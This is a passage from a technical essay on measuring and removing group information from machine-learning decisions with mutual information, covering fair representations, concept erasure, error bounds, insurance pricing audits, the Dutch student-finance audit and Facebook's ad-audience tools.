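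MIFair also handles more than two classes. Monnier and colleagues trained an image model to classify celebrities' hair as blond, brown or black. They defined four groups by sex and by whether the image labels describe the person as chubby. The strongest penalty reduced the information by 96% and accuracy by 9.1%.

### When the recorded labels are unfair

All these accuracies measure agreement with recorded outcomes. If the records are biased, a loss of accuracy can be an improvement.

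Suppose half of each of two equal groups deserve a loan, but the records wrongly list two fifths of the deserving people in the second group as undeserving. A model that reproduces the records is 100% accurate when tested against them, but its true accuracy is 90%. A model that correctly identifies the deserving people is 90% accurate against the records and 100% accurate in reality, and its decisions carry no information about S. A benchmark that uses these records would therefore show fairness lowering accuracy by ten points, although it raises true accuracy by ten.

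Defrance and colleagues tested this with data on 856 school students that includes both people's guesses about how the students would do and the students' actual results. They trained models on the guesses. Fairer models tended to be less accurate when judged against the guesses but more accurate when judged against the actual results. The sample is small and the actual results may contain some bias too, but few datasets allow such a comparison.

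*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments that introduced label bias by changing some of a disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative. This harmed fairness considerably more than reducing the group's share of the training data did.

In the measured trade-off between accuracy and fairness, label errors distort only accuracy when the penalty is on I(Ŷ;S), but can distort both when the penalty is for separation or equal opportunity. For example, *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) increased label corruption from 50% to 75% in a task where a model marks out regions of a picture. The performance gap between groups fell from 11.4% to 10.0% when measured against the corrupted labels, but rose from 5.5% to 17.0% when measured against clean labels.

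### When the population changes

These experiments also test each model on people from the same dataset as its training data. A bank's future applicants may differ from its past ones, and a model that has learned to cancel a group difference may fail when that difference changes.

The weights from Kamishima and colleagues' synthetic test are an extreme example. The model cancels a difference of exactly +1 in one group and −1 in the other. If the difference shrinks by 5%, to +0.95 and −0.95, the groups become slightly more alike, but the weights are so large that the model selects about 86% of one group and 8% of the other. This gap of 78 percentage points is twice the gap without a penalty. Smaller weights would make a model less fragile, but a test on held-out records from the original population would not reveal the problem in either case.

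## Experiments that remove proxies from features and representations

A penalty on I(Ŷ;S) applies to one model and one task. A developer can instead change the data before any model uses it, either by dropping features or by replacing them with a learned representation that carries less information about S. Other organisations can then train their own models on the changed data.

### Choosing which features to drop

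The obvious method, dropping the features that individually carry the most information about S, misses proxies that features form in combination. Suppose every applicant to a bank belongs to a couple, a man and a woman, with a joint account. The bank knows whether the applicant is the first-named holder, and whether the first-named holder is a man. Half of the applicants are named first, half of the accounts name the man first, and the two facts are independent. Each fact alone carries zero bits about the applicant's sex, but together they reveal it exactly, providing one bit of entirely synergistic information.

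Suppose also that the bank's staff approved 60% of men and 40% of women, regardless of anything else. Neither fact alone helps predict these decisions, so both would appear useless and harmless in a ranking of single features. A model trained on both facts could still learn to approve every man and no woman.

Khodadadian, Nafea and colleagues (2021), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection*, therefore score sets of features. For a set X_T, they define

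accuracy = I(Y; X_T | S, all other features)

discrimination = Red(Y : X_T, S) × I(X_T;S) × I(X_T;S|Y).

Red is the redundant information about the target, which the features and S each provide on their own. The discrimination score is a product, so it is zero if the features are unrelated to the target, unrelated to S, or unrelated to S among people with the same outcome. The score is useful only for comparisons and is not measured in bits.

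They convert scores for sets of features into scores for single features with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among players. A feature's Shapley value is the average increase in the score when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features. In the joint-account example, each fact alone scores zero for discrimination, and the pair scores 0.029 × 1 × 0.971 = 0.028. The whole increase comes when the second fact is added, and each fact is second in one of the two orders, so each gets 0.014. Both get zero for accuracy, because neither fact helps predict the decisions once sex is known.

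A feature's final score is its accuracy minus α times its discrimination, where the developer chooses α. Both facts have negative scores, so the developer would drop both. But dropping either one would be enough, since the other is harmless alone. It is therefore better to recompute the scores after each removal.

The factor I(X_T;S|Y) causes a more serious problem. If a feature records the staff's past decisions exactly, it equals the target, so this factor is zero. The feature alone then has a discrimination score of zero, even though a model that uses it will reproduce all of the staff's bias. The fairness criterion of separation has the same weakness.

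Khodadadian and colleagues applied the scores to records that the news organisation ProPublica collected on 5,334 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. The target is whether police arrested the defendant again within two years, and S is race. The last column of the table follows from the two scores.

| Feature | Accuracy score, hundredths | Discrimination score, millionths | α at which the final score is zero |
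| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age | 1.79 | 6.09 | 2,900 |
| Charge degree | 0.17 | 1.39 | 1,200 |
| Gender | 0.42 | 1.68 | 2,500 |
| Number of prior offences | 3.61 | 5.05 | 7,200 |
| Length of stay in custody | 1.83 | 2.31 | 7,900 |

They then trained neural networks, leaving out one feature at a time. Dropping age or prior offences reduced the racial difference in predictions the most, as expected from the discrimination scores, but prior offences are also the most useful feature for prediction. Dropping charge degree or gender hardly affected the error. A developer who raises α and drops each feature when its score turns negative would start with charge degree and gender, which do little harm. There is also no obvious reason to choose an α of 2,000 over one of 5,000.

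The method assumes that race affects re-arrest only through the listed features. This assumption fails if, for example, police patrol black neighbourhoods more heavily. The number of sets also doubles with each added feature, from 32 for five features to over a billion for 30.

### Learned representations and their guarantee

Dropping a feature discards everything in it, including information that has nothing to do with S. A learned representation can be more selective. An encoder, usually a neural network, turns each person's features X into a list of numbers Z, and training looks for an encoder that makes

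I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;S)

as large as possible. The weight β sets how much information about the target the developer will give up to remove information about S. In practice, the loss of a model that predicts Y from Z usually stands in for I(Z;Y).

The main attraction is a guarantee for every later model that uses only Z:

I(Ŷ;S) ≤ I(Z;S).

This is the bound by latent dependence, with Z in place of X. It holds for any task and any model, including one designed to discriminate.

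The words "only Z" matter, though, because Z can reveal sex when combined with other information. Suppose the bank releases a representation that contains only whether the applicant is the first-named account holder. On its own, this carries no information about sex. But a company that already knows whether the first-named holder is a man can combine the two facts to recover every applicant's sex.

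The guarantee also covers only independence, because separation depends on the target, which the later user chooses. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a 2021 proof by Lechner and colleagues that no features can be fair for every later task.

### Two ways to limit the information

Song, Kalluri and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Controllable Fair Representations*, considered a data owner who does not know what later users will predict. Without a target, they asked the representation to retain as much as possible about the features beyond what S reveals:

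maximise I(X;Z|S), subject to I(Z;S) < ε.

Neither quantity is easy to compute, so they approximated both. For I(X;Z|S), they trained a decoder to reconstruct a person's features from Z and S. A better reconstruction means Z must contain more information about those features beyond what S provides.

For I(Z;S), they used two approximations. The variational method relies on an encoder that adds noise, so that each person has a distribution of possible representations, q(z|x,s). For any fixed reference distribution p(z), such as a bell curve,

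I(Z;S) ≤ I(Z;X,S) ≤ E[ KL( q(z|x,s) ‖ p(z) ) ],

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is a true upper bound, but it limits information about everything. If the bound is zero, everybody has the same distribution of representations, and Z is useless.

The adversarial method trains a second network, the adversary, to predict S from Z, while the encoder learns to make it fail:

min over encoders, max over adversaries, of E[ log p(s|z) − log p(s) ].

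Here p(s|z) is the probability that the adversary assigns to the person's true group, and p(s) is that group's share of the population. The expression equals I(Z;S) only for the best possible adversary, and any other adversary gives a lower value. Song and colleagues therefore guarantee only that I(Z;S) is at most the adversary's value plus its shortfall from the best adversary's value, and the size of that shortfall is unknown in practice.

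They showed that several earlier methods approximate this scheme with fixed penalty weights, which a user has to tune by trial and error. Their own method adjusts the weights during training, increasing a weight whenever the representation exceeds the corresponding limit. On the census income data, they set a limit of 0.10 on the information about sex and measured 0.06 to 0.10. On a set of over 60,000 patients with 18 combinations of age and gender, the limit was 0.30 and the measured values were 0.17 to 0.28. A single run produced more informative representations than a search over 25 fixed settings.

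These limits still allow large gaps in selection rates. If the unit is nats, as is usual for such losses, and a third of the people are women, a limit of 0.10 guarantees only that the gap is at most 47 percentage points. An ordinary model trained on the census data has a gap of about 19 points. In one census experiment, the variational bound was 9.95, although information about sex can never exceed one bit, so the only evidence of fairness there came from the adversary and from estimates on test data.

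### Computing the information neuron by neuron

Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Representations with Stochastically Quantized Neural Networks*, wanted to avoid both the adversary and the variational bound. They argue that mutual information is ill-defined in ordinary neural networks. I(Z;S) never exceeds H(S), so they are wrong that it is infinite when Z takes continuous values. But there is still a real problem, because a layer that transforms its input reversibly retains all the information about S, however well it scrambles the input, and so small changes to the weights don't change the true value of I(Z;S).

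Their solution is a layer of random neurons, each of which outputs 1 with a probability that depends on the person's features, and 0 otherwise. These probabilities are averaged within each group, and the formula that the prejudice remover applies to predictions then gives the exact mutual information between the neuron's output and S in the training data. The training penalty is the sum of this mutual information over all the neurons.

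This sum can be smaller than the information in the whole layer, although Cerrato and colleagues offer a proof that it cannot. Their proof wrongly assumes that TC(Z;S), the sum minus the layer's information, is never negative. If one neuron outputs whether the applicant is the first-named account holder and another outputs whether the first-named holder is a man, each carries zero bits about the applicant's sex, so the penalty is zero, but together they carry one bit. The penalty therefore misses proxies formed by combinations of neurons, just as a ranking of single features misses those formed by combinations of features.

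A second version of their method counts how often each pattern of outputs occurs in each group, which does detect combinations. But the number of patterns doubles with each added neuron, reaching 1,024 with ten neurons, so the counts soon become too small to be reliable.

In experiments on the census data and the Florida arrest data, the counting version balanced accuracy and fairness better than an adversarial model and a variational one. On the arrest data, the fairness of the neuron-by-neuron version rose predictably with its penalty weight (correlation 0.92), while the adversarial model showed little relationship between the two. However, a random forest trained to recover S from the neuron-by-neuron representations of the arrest data could still infer a fair amount about race.

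Elhabebe and colleagues combined a mutual-information penalty with adversaries in their glaucoma model, which learns from eye scans paired with clinical notes. Since the notes often mention race or sex, they used a language model to remove or randomise these details. Compared with a standard model, theirs reduced the selection-rate gap by race from 9.7 to 3.2 percentage points and raised the AUC from 68.4 to 74.0. On a second dataset, from Egypt, it had the smallest gaps by gender and age, but several other models were more accurate. Small gaps in one model's predictions don't show how much information about protected attributes another model could recover from the representation.

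### What a fresh classifier recovers

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained encoders on tweets for two tasks: predicting whether a tweet had contained a positive or a negative emoji, and predicting whether it had mentioned another user. An adversary tried to predict the author's race, gender or age from the encoder's output, and the encoder was trained to prevent this. The data contained equal numbers from each group in each class, so guessing an author's group would be right 50% of the time.

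During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to around 50% and stayed there, which by the usual standard meant that the encoder had removed the attribute. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, on the same data and with the same architecture as the adversary.

The last column of the table gives the minimum information about the attribute needed to reach the attacker's accuracy. For two groups of equal size, this minimum is 1 − H(accuracy), ignoring sampling error.

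| Task and attribute | Task accuracy without and with adversary, % | Attacker without adversary, % | Attacker with adversary, % | Information left, at least, bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emoji, race | 67.4 and 64.7 | 64.5 | 56.0 | 0.010 |
| Mention, race | 81.2 and 81.5 | 71.5 | 63.1 | 0.050 |
| Mention, gender | 77.5 and 75.6 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 0.021 |
| Mention, age | 74.7 and 72.5 | 59.4 | 57.3 | 0.015 |

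Adversarial training removed information, especially about race. But in the mention task, more information about race remained than the 0.029 bits in the 60/40 lending example. The race labels came from a method that used authors' language and location, so these figures partly measure how well the encoder hid dialect.

The attacker did even better on new tweets not used in the adversarial training, predicting race in the emoji task with 59.7% accuracy instead of 56.0%. Larger adversaries, heavier penalties and multiple adversaries helped in some cases, but none removed the attribute completely. Using five adversaries at once reduced the attacker's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could no longer learn the emoji task.

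Attackers also recovered the attributes from the encoder's own training data, so overfitting doesn't explain the result. Rare words may be part of the explanation, since the tweets that attackers consistently classified correctly contained words that appeared less often in the encoder's training data.

### Why a defeated adversary proves little

Like neural estimators, the adversary gives a lower bound on the information, and a weak network can drive that bound to zero. Training the encoder and adversary simultaneously makes the problem worse, because the encoder has to defeat only the current adversary. For example, an encoder could mark men with +1 and women with −1, and swap the signs whenever the adversary has learned them. The adversary would be right about half the time over training, but once the encoder stopped changing, anyone could read each person's sex from the representation.

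If the groups differ in size, a representation can carry information about group membership even when the best possible classifier does no better than guessing. Suppose 30% of people belong to a minority, and a representation has two equally common values, A and B. The minority makes up 45% of people with A and 15% of people with B. The best guess is always "majority", which is right 70% of the time, the same as without the representation. But the representation carries 0.08 bits about group membership, and a bank that approves everyone with A would approve 75% of the minority and 39% of the majority. An auditor should therefore measure how much the attacker's probabilities improve, as well as how often its best guess is right.

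### Erasing an attribute from an existing representation

Since then, much of the research has turned to concept erasure, which usually modifies the output of a finished model without retraining it. LEACE, a common method, changes the representation as little as possible while giving every group the same average. No linear classifier can then predict S better than a constant, at least on the data used for fitting.

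Nonlinear classifiers may still separate the groups after LEACE. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows an example in which a curved boundary does so. In the simpler joint-account example, men and women have the same average on both facts, so LEACE would change nothing, even though the two facts together reveal everyone's sex.

Methods designed against nonlinear classifiers have had mixed results. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested how well earlier methods removed race from representations of tweets and gender from representations of short biographies. After the best earlier method was applied, nonlinear attackers still beat guessing by 8 to 14 percentage points. Their own method, Obliviator, brought the attackers close to guessing by repeatedly transforming the representation to reduce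 HSIC, a measure of dependence that detects nonlinear relationships. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) also reports near-random accuracy in some settings, using a method that makes the groups' distributions match. Attackers did worse when this method kept fewer dimensions of the representation, which suggests that thorough erasure can also discard other information.

In principle, erasure need not have this drawback. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) proves that if Z is independent of S, and a decoder can reconstruct the original features exactly from Z and S together, then Z retains as much information about the features as any representation independent of S can. In the joint-account example, keeping only whether the applicant is named first achieves this, because that fact and the applicant's sex together determine the other fact. Real encoders meet both conditions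 only approximately.

How much erasure lowers accuracy also depends on the model that encoded the text. Akbari and colleagues used occupation labels to guide the erasure of gender from encoded biographies. Accuracy in predicting occupations fell only mildly when a DeepSeek model had encoded the biographies, but it fell further with the older BERT model. They conclude that the loss partly reflects how each model entangles gender with occupation.

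### Information that remains within each outcome

A representation can be independent of S overall and still reveal it to someone who knows the outcome. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another repay loans, and a score averages one point higher for repayers than for defaulters in both groups. Before erasure, the first group's average score would be 0.2 points higher. To equalize the averages, erasure must lower the first group's scores by 0.2 points relative to those of people in the other group with the same outcome. Someone who knows who repaid can then use the score to help infer a person's group.

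He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict is unavoidable for linear classifiers. If S and the target are associated, a representation that hides S from these classifiers both overall and within each outcome cannot keep any linear signal about the target. *The Pokémon Theorem* gives the corresponding result for all predictive signal when base rates differ, extending the conflict between independence and separation from a single decision to a whole representation.

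He and colleagues studied the problem using 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The authorised task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, which indicates earlier treatment. About 88% of patients with a tube had a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. The diagnosis alone therefore predicts the tube with an AUC of 0.89, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing.

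After LEACE, an attacker who used only the representations did worse than this. Attackers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, but a common audit would conclude from the worse result that the representations leak nothing beyond the diagnosis. The same kind of leakage persisted in all four image models that the team tested on celebrity photographs, with 85 pairs of attributes.

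They propose a variant of LEACE that equalises the groups' averages within each outcome but keeps the overall difference that follows from the outcome. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the accuracy that linear models had lost under LEACE, with about as much leakage within each diagnosis as LEACE. The variant suits a hospital that accepts whatever the diagnosis reveals about a patient's group, but not a lender whose recorded outcomes are themselves the product of discrimination, because it deliberately preserves the group differences that follow from those outcomes.

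### A lower bound on error

Even a perfect method of erasure has a cost when the groups' recorded outcomes differ. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a simple lower bound. Let p₀ and p₁ be the two groups' shares of positive targets, and suppose a model selects the same share q of each group. A group's error rate is at least the difference between its share of positive targets and its share of positive predictions, because each error changes the count by at most one person. So

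error₀ + error₁ ≥ |p₀ − q| + |p₁ − q| ≥ |p₀ − p₁|.

If 60% of one group and 40% of the other repay, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points with any encoder or model, so at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more.

Allowing some dependence lowers the bound by the size of the selection-rate gap. For a representation, Pinsker's inequality puts this in terms of information. With π as one group's share of the population and I(Z;S) in nats,

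error₀ + error₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁| − √( I(Z;S) / (2π(1−π)) ).

In the 60/40 example with equal-sized groups, the error rates therefore still add up to at least 10 percentage points when a representation has 0.005 nats of information about S.

The bound weights both groups equally, unlike overall accuracy. If one group is only 1% of the population, a model can satisfy independence by matching the majority's repayment rate and making all its unavoidable errors in the minority. It would then misclassify 20% of the minority but only 0.2% of the whole population.

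Zhao and Gordon trained neural networks on the census income data, giving the adversary more weight in successive runs. In their data, the shares of men and women with high incomes differ by 19.7 percentage points. If a classifier's predictions are exactly independent of sex, its error rates for men and women must therefore add up to at least 19.7 percentage points.

| Adversary weight | Overall error, % | Sum of group error rates, points | Difference in error rates, points | Selection-rate gap, points |
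| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.7 | 27.5 | 11.5 | 18.9 |
| 1 | 16.2 | 28.6 | 10.6 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 16.6 | 29.5 | 10.6 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 20.1 | 36.0 | 11.2 | 2.8 |

Errors rise as the gap shrinks, which Zhao and Gordon take as confirmation of their theory. But the bound doesn't explain why errors rose further, because the model without an adversary already has a sum of 27.5, well above the bound. A weight of 5 removed most of the gap and lowered overall accuracy by less than one percentage point, while a weight of 50 lowered accuracy much more with little further benefit. Zhao and Gordon also proved that similar representations help to equalise error rates if the best decision rule is similar for both groups, but the difference in error rates hardly changed in this experiment.

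The bound may partly explain another result. Akbari and colleagues found that erasure reduced accuracy more when they skewed the tweets so that 80% of the happy ones and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English. They attribute this to a biased estimate of the dependence. But with equal numbers of happy and sad tweets, the skew also makes 80% of the tweets in African-American English happy, compared with 20% of the others. After perfect erasure, no classifier could be more than 70% accurate on data with the same skew.

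### Errors against which labels?

The bound applies to disagreements with the recorded target, which are mistakes only if the records are right. In the earlier example of biased loan records, half of each group deserve a loan, but the recorded rates are 50% and 30%. For any model that satisfies independence, the two groups' error rates, measured against the records, must therefore add up to at least 20 percentage points. They add up to exactly 20 for the model that judges every applicant correctly, even though it makes no real errors.

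The bound also applies to the true outcomes, with the true rates in place of the recorded ones. If the true rates are equal, the bound is zero, and independence need not reduce accuracy on the true outcomes. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other would in fact repay, the 20 points are real errors, some of them loans to people who will default and others refusals of people who would have repaid.

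## Audits of real decisions and tests of language models

Insurers have a stronger reason than most decision-makers to use features that vary with S, because a premium should roughly match the policyholder's expected claims. If young drivers have more accidents, an insurer will charge them more, even when one ethnic group has more young drivers than another. An auditor of premiums therefore has to separate a feature's information about driving from its information about S.

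### Distance from a proxy-free price

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, propose a way to do this. Let m(x,s) be the expected claims of a person with features x in group s. If an insurer leaves S out of an otherwise accurate model, the model's price is

Ŷ(x) = Σ m(x,s) P(s|x).

The sum runs over the groups, and P(s|x) is the chance that a person with features x belongs to group s. The model never receives S, but its price varies with x as if it had guessed the person's group. Lindholm and colleagues call this proxy discrimination. A price is free of it if the same weights apply to everyone:

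Ŷ(x) = c + Σ v_s m(x,s),

where neither the constant c nor the weights v_s depend on x. The weights cannot be negative and can add up to at most 1. A total below 1 means that the insurer replaces part of the risk-based price with a flat charge, which cannot discriminate by proxy because everyone pays it.

The measure finds the proxy-free price closest to the actual one, and divides the squared difference that remains by the variance of the actual price:

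PD = min E[ (Ŷ − c − Σ v_s m(X,s))² ] / Var(Ŷ)

It is 0 for a proxy-free price and 1 for a price uncorrelated with expected claims in every group. An auditor needs claims records that include S for at least some policyholders to estimate m(x,s), but doesn't need access to the pricing model.

In the paper's running example, a feature X is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a person's probability of being in the riskier group is X. Expected claims are 0.5 + X in the safer group and 1.5 + X in the riskier one. An accurate price that doesn't use group membership, S, is 0.5 + 2X. Half of that slope is the effect of X itself, and the other half arises because X predicts the group. The table compares this price with a proxy-free one and with one that has a steeper slope.

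| Price | PD | Share of price variance between groups | I(Ŷ;S), bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 + X | 0 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 + 2X | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 3X | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

Anyone who knows any one of these prices can work out X, so all three carry the same information about S. Mutual information therefore cannot distinguish the proxy-free price from the other two. Lindholm and colleagues don't discuss mutual information, but they argue more generally that proxy discrimination depends on how an insurer derives its prices, so the statistical relationship between prices and S cannot capture it.

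They do measure that relationship separately, in the third column, as the variance of the groups' average prices divided by the variance of all prices. This ratio is zero when every group pays the same average premium, which insurers typically monitor already. Unlike mutual information, it also takes account of how much prices differ. Suppose premiums are whole numbers of pounds with the same distribution in two equal groups, except that everyone in one group pays an extra penny. The pennies reveal everyone's group, so the mutual information is one bit, but the variance between groups is practically zero.

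Lindholm and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that equal averages don't guarantee independence. They use variance for PD as well because the remainder of a least-squares fit is a variance, which they can divide among the features with Shapley values.

### A motor portfolio with recorded ethnicity

The team applied both measures to a motor insurance portfolio from around 2000, with 165,511 policy-years and 41,608 claims. The insurer recorded policyholders' ethnicity but didn't use it for pricing. The paper replaces the names of the five ethnic groups with random numbers to protect the insurer. Group 1, about 9% of the portfolio, made 36 claims per 100 policy-years, compared with 23 to 26 in the other groups.

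The prices in the table come from the team's own neural network, so they are not the premiums that customers paid.

| Price | Share of price variance between groups | PD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses ethnicity | 0.089 | 0.0092 |
| Omits ethnicity | 0.064 | 0.0028 |
| Proxy-free | 0.053 | 0 |

The between-group share for the proxy-free price is 60% of the share for the price that uses ethnicity. An insurer could therefore eliminate proxy discrimination in this sense and still charge ethnic groups quite different average premiums.

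A PD of 0.0028 is small partly because PD is a ratio of variances. Its square root is 0.053, so prices typically differ from the nearest proxy-free price by about 5% of their standard deviation. Lindholm and colleagues compared this PD with the effect of deliberately distorting the model and concluded that it was substantial.

The average also does not show that PD is concentrated among young drivers in group 1, peaking at around age 20. One rating factor, which the paper calls covariate 17, contributes most. Its third level includes 17% of group 1 but less than 2% of every other group. Given the sizes of the groups, about two thirds of the drivers at that level must belong to group 1. For some of them, the price is based on up to 0.06 more claims a year than the nearest proxy-free price, in a portfolio that averages 0.25. Covariate 17 as a whole provides only about 0.04 bits of information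 about ethnicity, because only 2% of drivers are at its third level.

### Separating the two effects with derivatives

PD can be zero even when a model uses X as a proxy for the group. Suppose that in the running example the riskier group tends to have *low* values of X, so that a person's chance of belonging to it is 0.75 − 0.5X. An accurate model without S then gives a price of 1.25 + 0.5X. X still serves as a proxy for the group, but this now makes the price rise less steeply with X instead of more steeply. A proxy-free price that gives half weight to risk and adds a flat charge can have the same formula, so PD is zero.

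Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, use a method that does detect this. They calculate the price of a person with features x when the guess about the group comes from a second set of features, x′:

ν(x,x′) = Σ m(x,s) P(s|x′)

Changing a feature slightly in x while holding x′ fixed gives the feature's direct effect on the price, and changing it in x′ while holding x fixed gives the proxy effect. These effects add up to the total change in the price. With two groups, the proxy effect is the change in the probability of belonging to group 1 multiplied by the difference in expected claims, m(x,1) − m(x,0).

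The direct effect is 1 in both versions of the example. The proxy effect is 1 in the original, which gives a slope of 2, and −0.5 in the version that PD misses, which gives a slope of 0.5. Derivatives therefore show the sign of the effect for each feature and each policyholder, whereas mutual information gives one unsigned average.

Abootalebi and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 motor policies from a 2015 pricing competition, with sex as the sensitive attribute. Women's expected claims costs were about 33% lower than those of men with the same other features, and older policyholders were slightly more likely to be men. Each extra year of age therefore raises the price slightly because the policyholder is more likely to be a man. At the portfolio's average share of women, 37%, the fitted figures imply that this increase is about 0.08% of a man's price. The direct effect of age was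 much larger. When the team made the link between age and sex about ten times as strong, the proxy effects also grew about tenfold, but the direct effect was still larger.

The model predicted sex from age alone, so every other feature necessarily has a proxy effect of zero. The team reports that age was the only clearly significant predictor of sex, which is surprising because the recorded occupations include "housewife".

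Their second dataset has 172,559 policyholders and eleven rating factors, all categorical. Since a category has no derivative, they assigned each combination of categories a position in a continuous space. They then averaged the derivatives along a straight line between a person's actual profile and the same profile with one category changed. For 1,000 policyholders, the median direct effect of such a change was 9.6% of the average premium, and the median proxy effect was 0.24%.

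In one case the effects had opposite signs. An influential category was associated with fewer claims, but it was also more common among women, who claimed slightly more often than otherwise similar men. Inferring sex from the category therefore offset part of the discount. Abootalebi and colleagues conclude that proxy effects in these two portfolios are too small to justify costly changes to pricing. They warn against assuming the same of other portfolios or attributes, and the ethnicity results support that caution.

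### The Dutch student finance checks

From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used simple rules to help decide which students to investigate. Students could receive a grant for living away from their parents, and the agency wanted to find those who didn't live at the address they gave. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues describe the rules in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*. Students scored higher if they were in vocational education, were younger, or lived close to their parents. Scores ran from 0 to 180, and the agency treated students in the top two risk categories as high risk. Its staff then followed written instructions to choose whom to investigate.

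The rules used no information about migration background, so any dependence had to be proxy bias.

The agency could not measure the disparity from its own records, so Algorithm Audit's first audit used aggregate figures on students' countries of birth and origin from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office. The audit compared how often the rules classified students as high risk and found that the rules disadvantaged students with a non-European migration background relative to those with a Dutch or other European background. The published analysis covers 298,882 students from 2014 and 2019, while the rules scored more than 350,000 students over the whole period.

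In 2024 the responsible minister apologised for indirect discrimination on behalf of the government and announced €61 million in compensation. The disparity had gone unnoticed for more than ten years, although an auditor needed only group totals to find it.

The comparison tests independence and doesn't show whether the high-risk students were in fact more likely to misuse the grant. Evidence on this would matter if the agency tried to justify the disparity under European law. Holstege and colleagues say that the rules lacked justification. Records of past investigations would be unreliable evidence, because an agency discovers misuse mainly among the people it investigates.

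The team then repeated the audit without the migration data, to see what an auditor could find without figures from the statistics office. Their program repeatedly splits the students into clusters with similar features, each time dividing the cluster in which risk classifications vary most. The cluster with the highest share of high-risk students had more people in vocational education and more who lived near their parents. It also had more students aged 15 to 18 or 25 to 50. These characteristics matched the groups the first audit had found to be disadvantaged.

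This confirms less than it seems to, because the program grouped students by the features that the rules use and looked for high values of the rules' output. It was therefore likely to rediscover the rules regardless of how they related to migration background. Only the official statistics could show that the cluster mattered for discrimination by origin, so Holstege and colleagues present clustering as a starting point for human experts.

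### Subgroups that appear by chance

Clustering can also help when an auditor knows S but suspects that discrimination affects only some people. In *Uncovering algorithmic inequity*, Marko, Neagu and Anand (2026) combine several clustering algorithms with conditional mutual information, I(Ŷ;S|C), where C is the cluster. They report statistically significant discrimination in real datasets, especially against people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group.

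Conditioning helps detect discrimination concentrated in a small cluster of applicants. Suppose a bank approves 80% of one group and 20% of the other in a cluster containing 5% of its applicants, and approves 50% of both groups elsewhere. If the two groups are the same size in each cluster, the overall gap is only 3 points and I(Ŷ;S) is 0.00065 bits. Conditioning on the cluster raises the figure to 0.014 bits, about twenty times as much. All of it comes from the one cluster, so the auditor should report each cluster's contribution as well as the average.

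However, a search for the worst cluster will always find one, even if decisions are random. Suppose a bank approves half of all applicants by lottery, and an auditor divides 5,000 applicants into 50 clusters, each with 50 people from each group. Within a cluster, the difference between the groups' approval rates has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The largest difference will typically be about 25 points. If the auditor tests every cluster at the usual 5% level, there is a 92% chance that at least one will look significant.

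The danger is greater if the algorithm uses the decisions to form the clusters, because it then favors clusters with chance differences. The significance that Marko and colleagues report is therefore convincing only to the extent that their tests account for the whole search. Agreement between several clustering algorithms doesn't remove the problem, since they can all find the same chance pattern in the same records.

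Holstege and colleagues added two safeguards to their program. They form the clusters with one part of the data and test them on another. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. In their simulations, the two together kept the program from reporting differences that did not exist.

These safeguards make real discrimination harder to detect. In the lottery example, the correction raises the gap needed for significance in a given cluster from 20 to 33 points. If the auditor also sets aside half the records for testing, each cluster has 50 people and the required gap rises to 47 points. It is better to pick the worst cluster from the first half of the records and test only that one in the second half, which requires a gap of 28 points.

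*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) criticises audits that compare a single estimate with a fixed threshold, because this ignores sampling error, especially in small groups defined by several attributes. It proposes a hypothesis test that adapts to group size.

### Facebook audiences without demographic features

Facebook provided an unusual test of deleting sensitive features from a large working system. Its Lookalike Audiences tool took an advertiser's list of people, such as existing customers, and found other users who resembled them. In a 2019 settlement with civil rights groups, the company agreed to offer a modified tool for housing, employment and credit advertisements. This tool, Special Ad Audiences, did not use age, sex, postcode or certain other features.

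Both versions were available at the same time, so researchers could give them the same list and compare the results. Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues did this in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, which first appeared in 2019. They started from lists with known demographic skews and measured the skews in the resulting audiences, using voter records to study race. The modified tool's audiences were still biased by sex, age and race. Its remaining inputs, including people's activity on Facebook, evidently carried enough information to reproduce much of the original pattern.

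Mutual information would understate such a result, as it does the exclusion of a very small minority. Suppose half of all users are men, and a tool selects 1% of users as the audience for a job advertisement. If 80% of that audience are men, a man is four times as likely as a woman to be selected, but the mutual information between selection and sex is only 0.003 bits.

In June 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, settled a housing discrimination case with the US Justice Department. It agreed to withdraw its Special Ad Audiences tool and to build a system that compares the people who see a housing advertisement with everyone eligible to see it. The system adjusts delivery to reduce differences by sex and estimated race. Under targets announced in January 2023, differences by sex had to be at most 10% for 91.7% of the covered advertisements, and differences by race had to be at most 10% for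 81% of them. Court oversight was due to last until June 2026.

Meta thus went from withholding sensitive attributes to measuring outcomes by group. Measuring outcomes by race meant estimating the attribute that the earlier reform had tried to keep out of the system, and inferring ethnicity introduces errors.

### Language models and the weight of evidence

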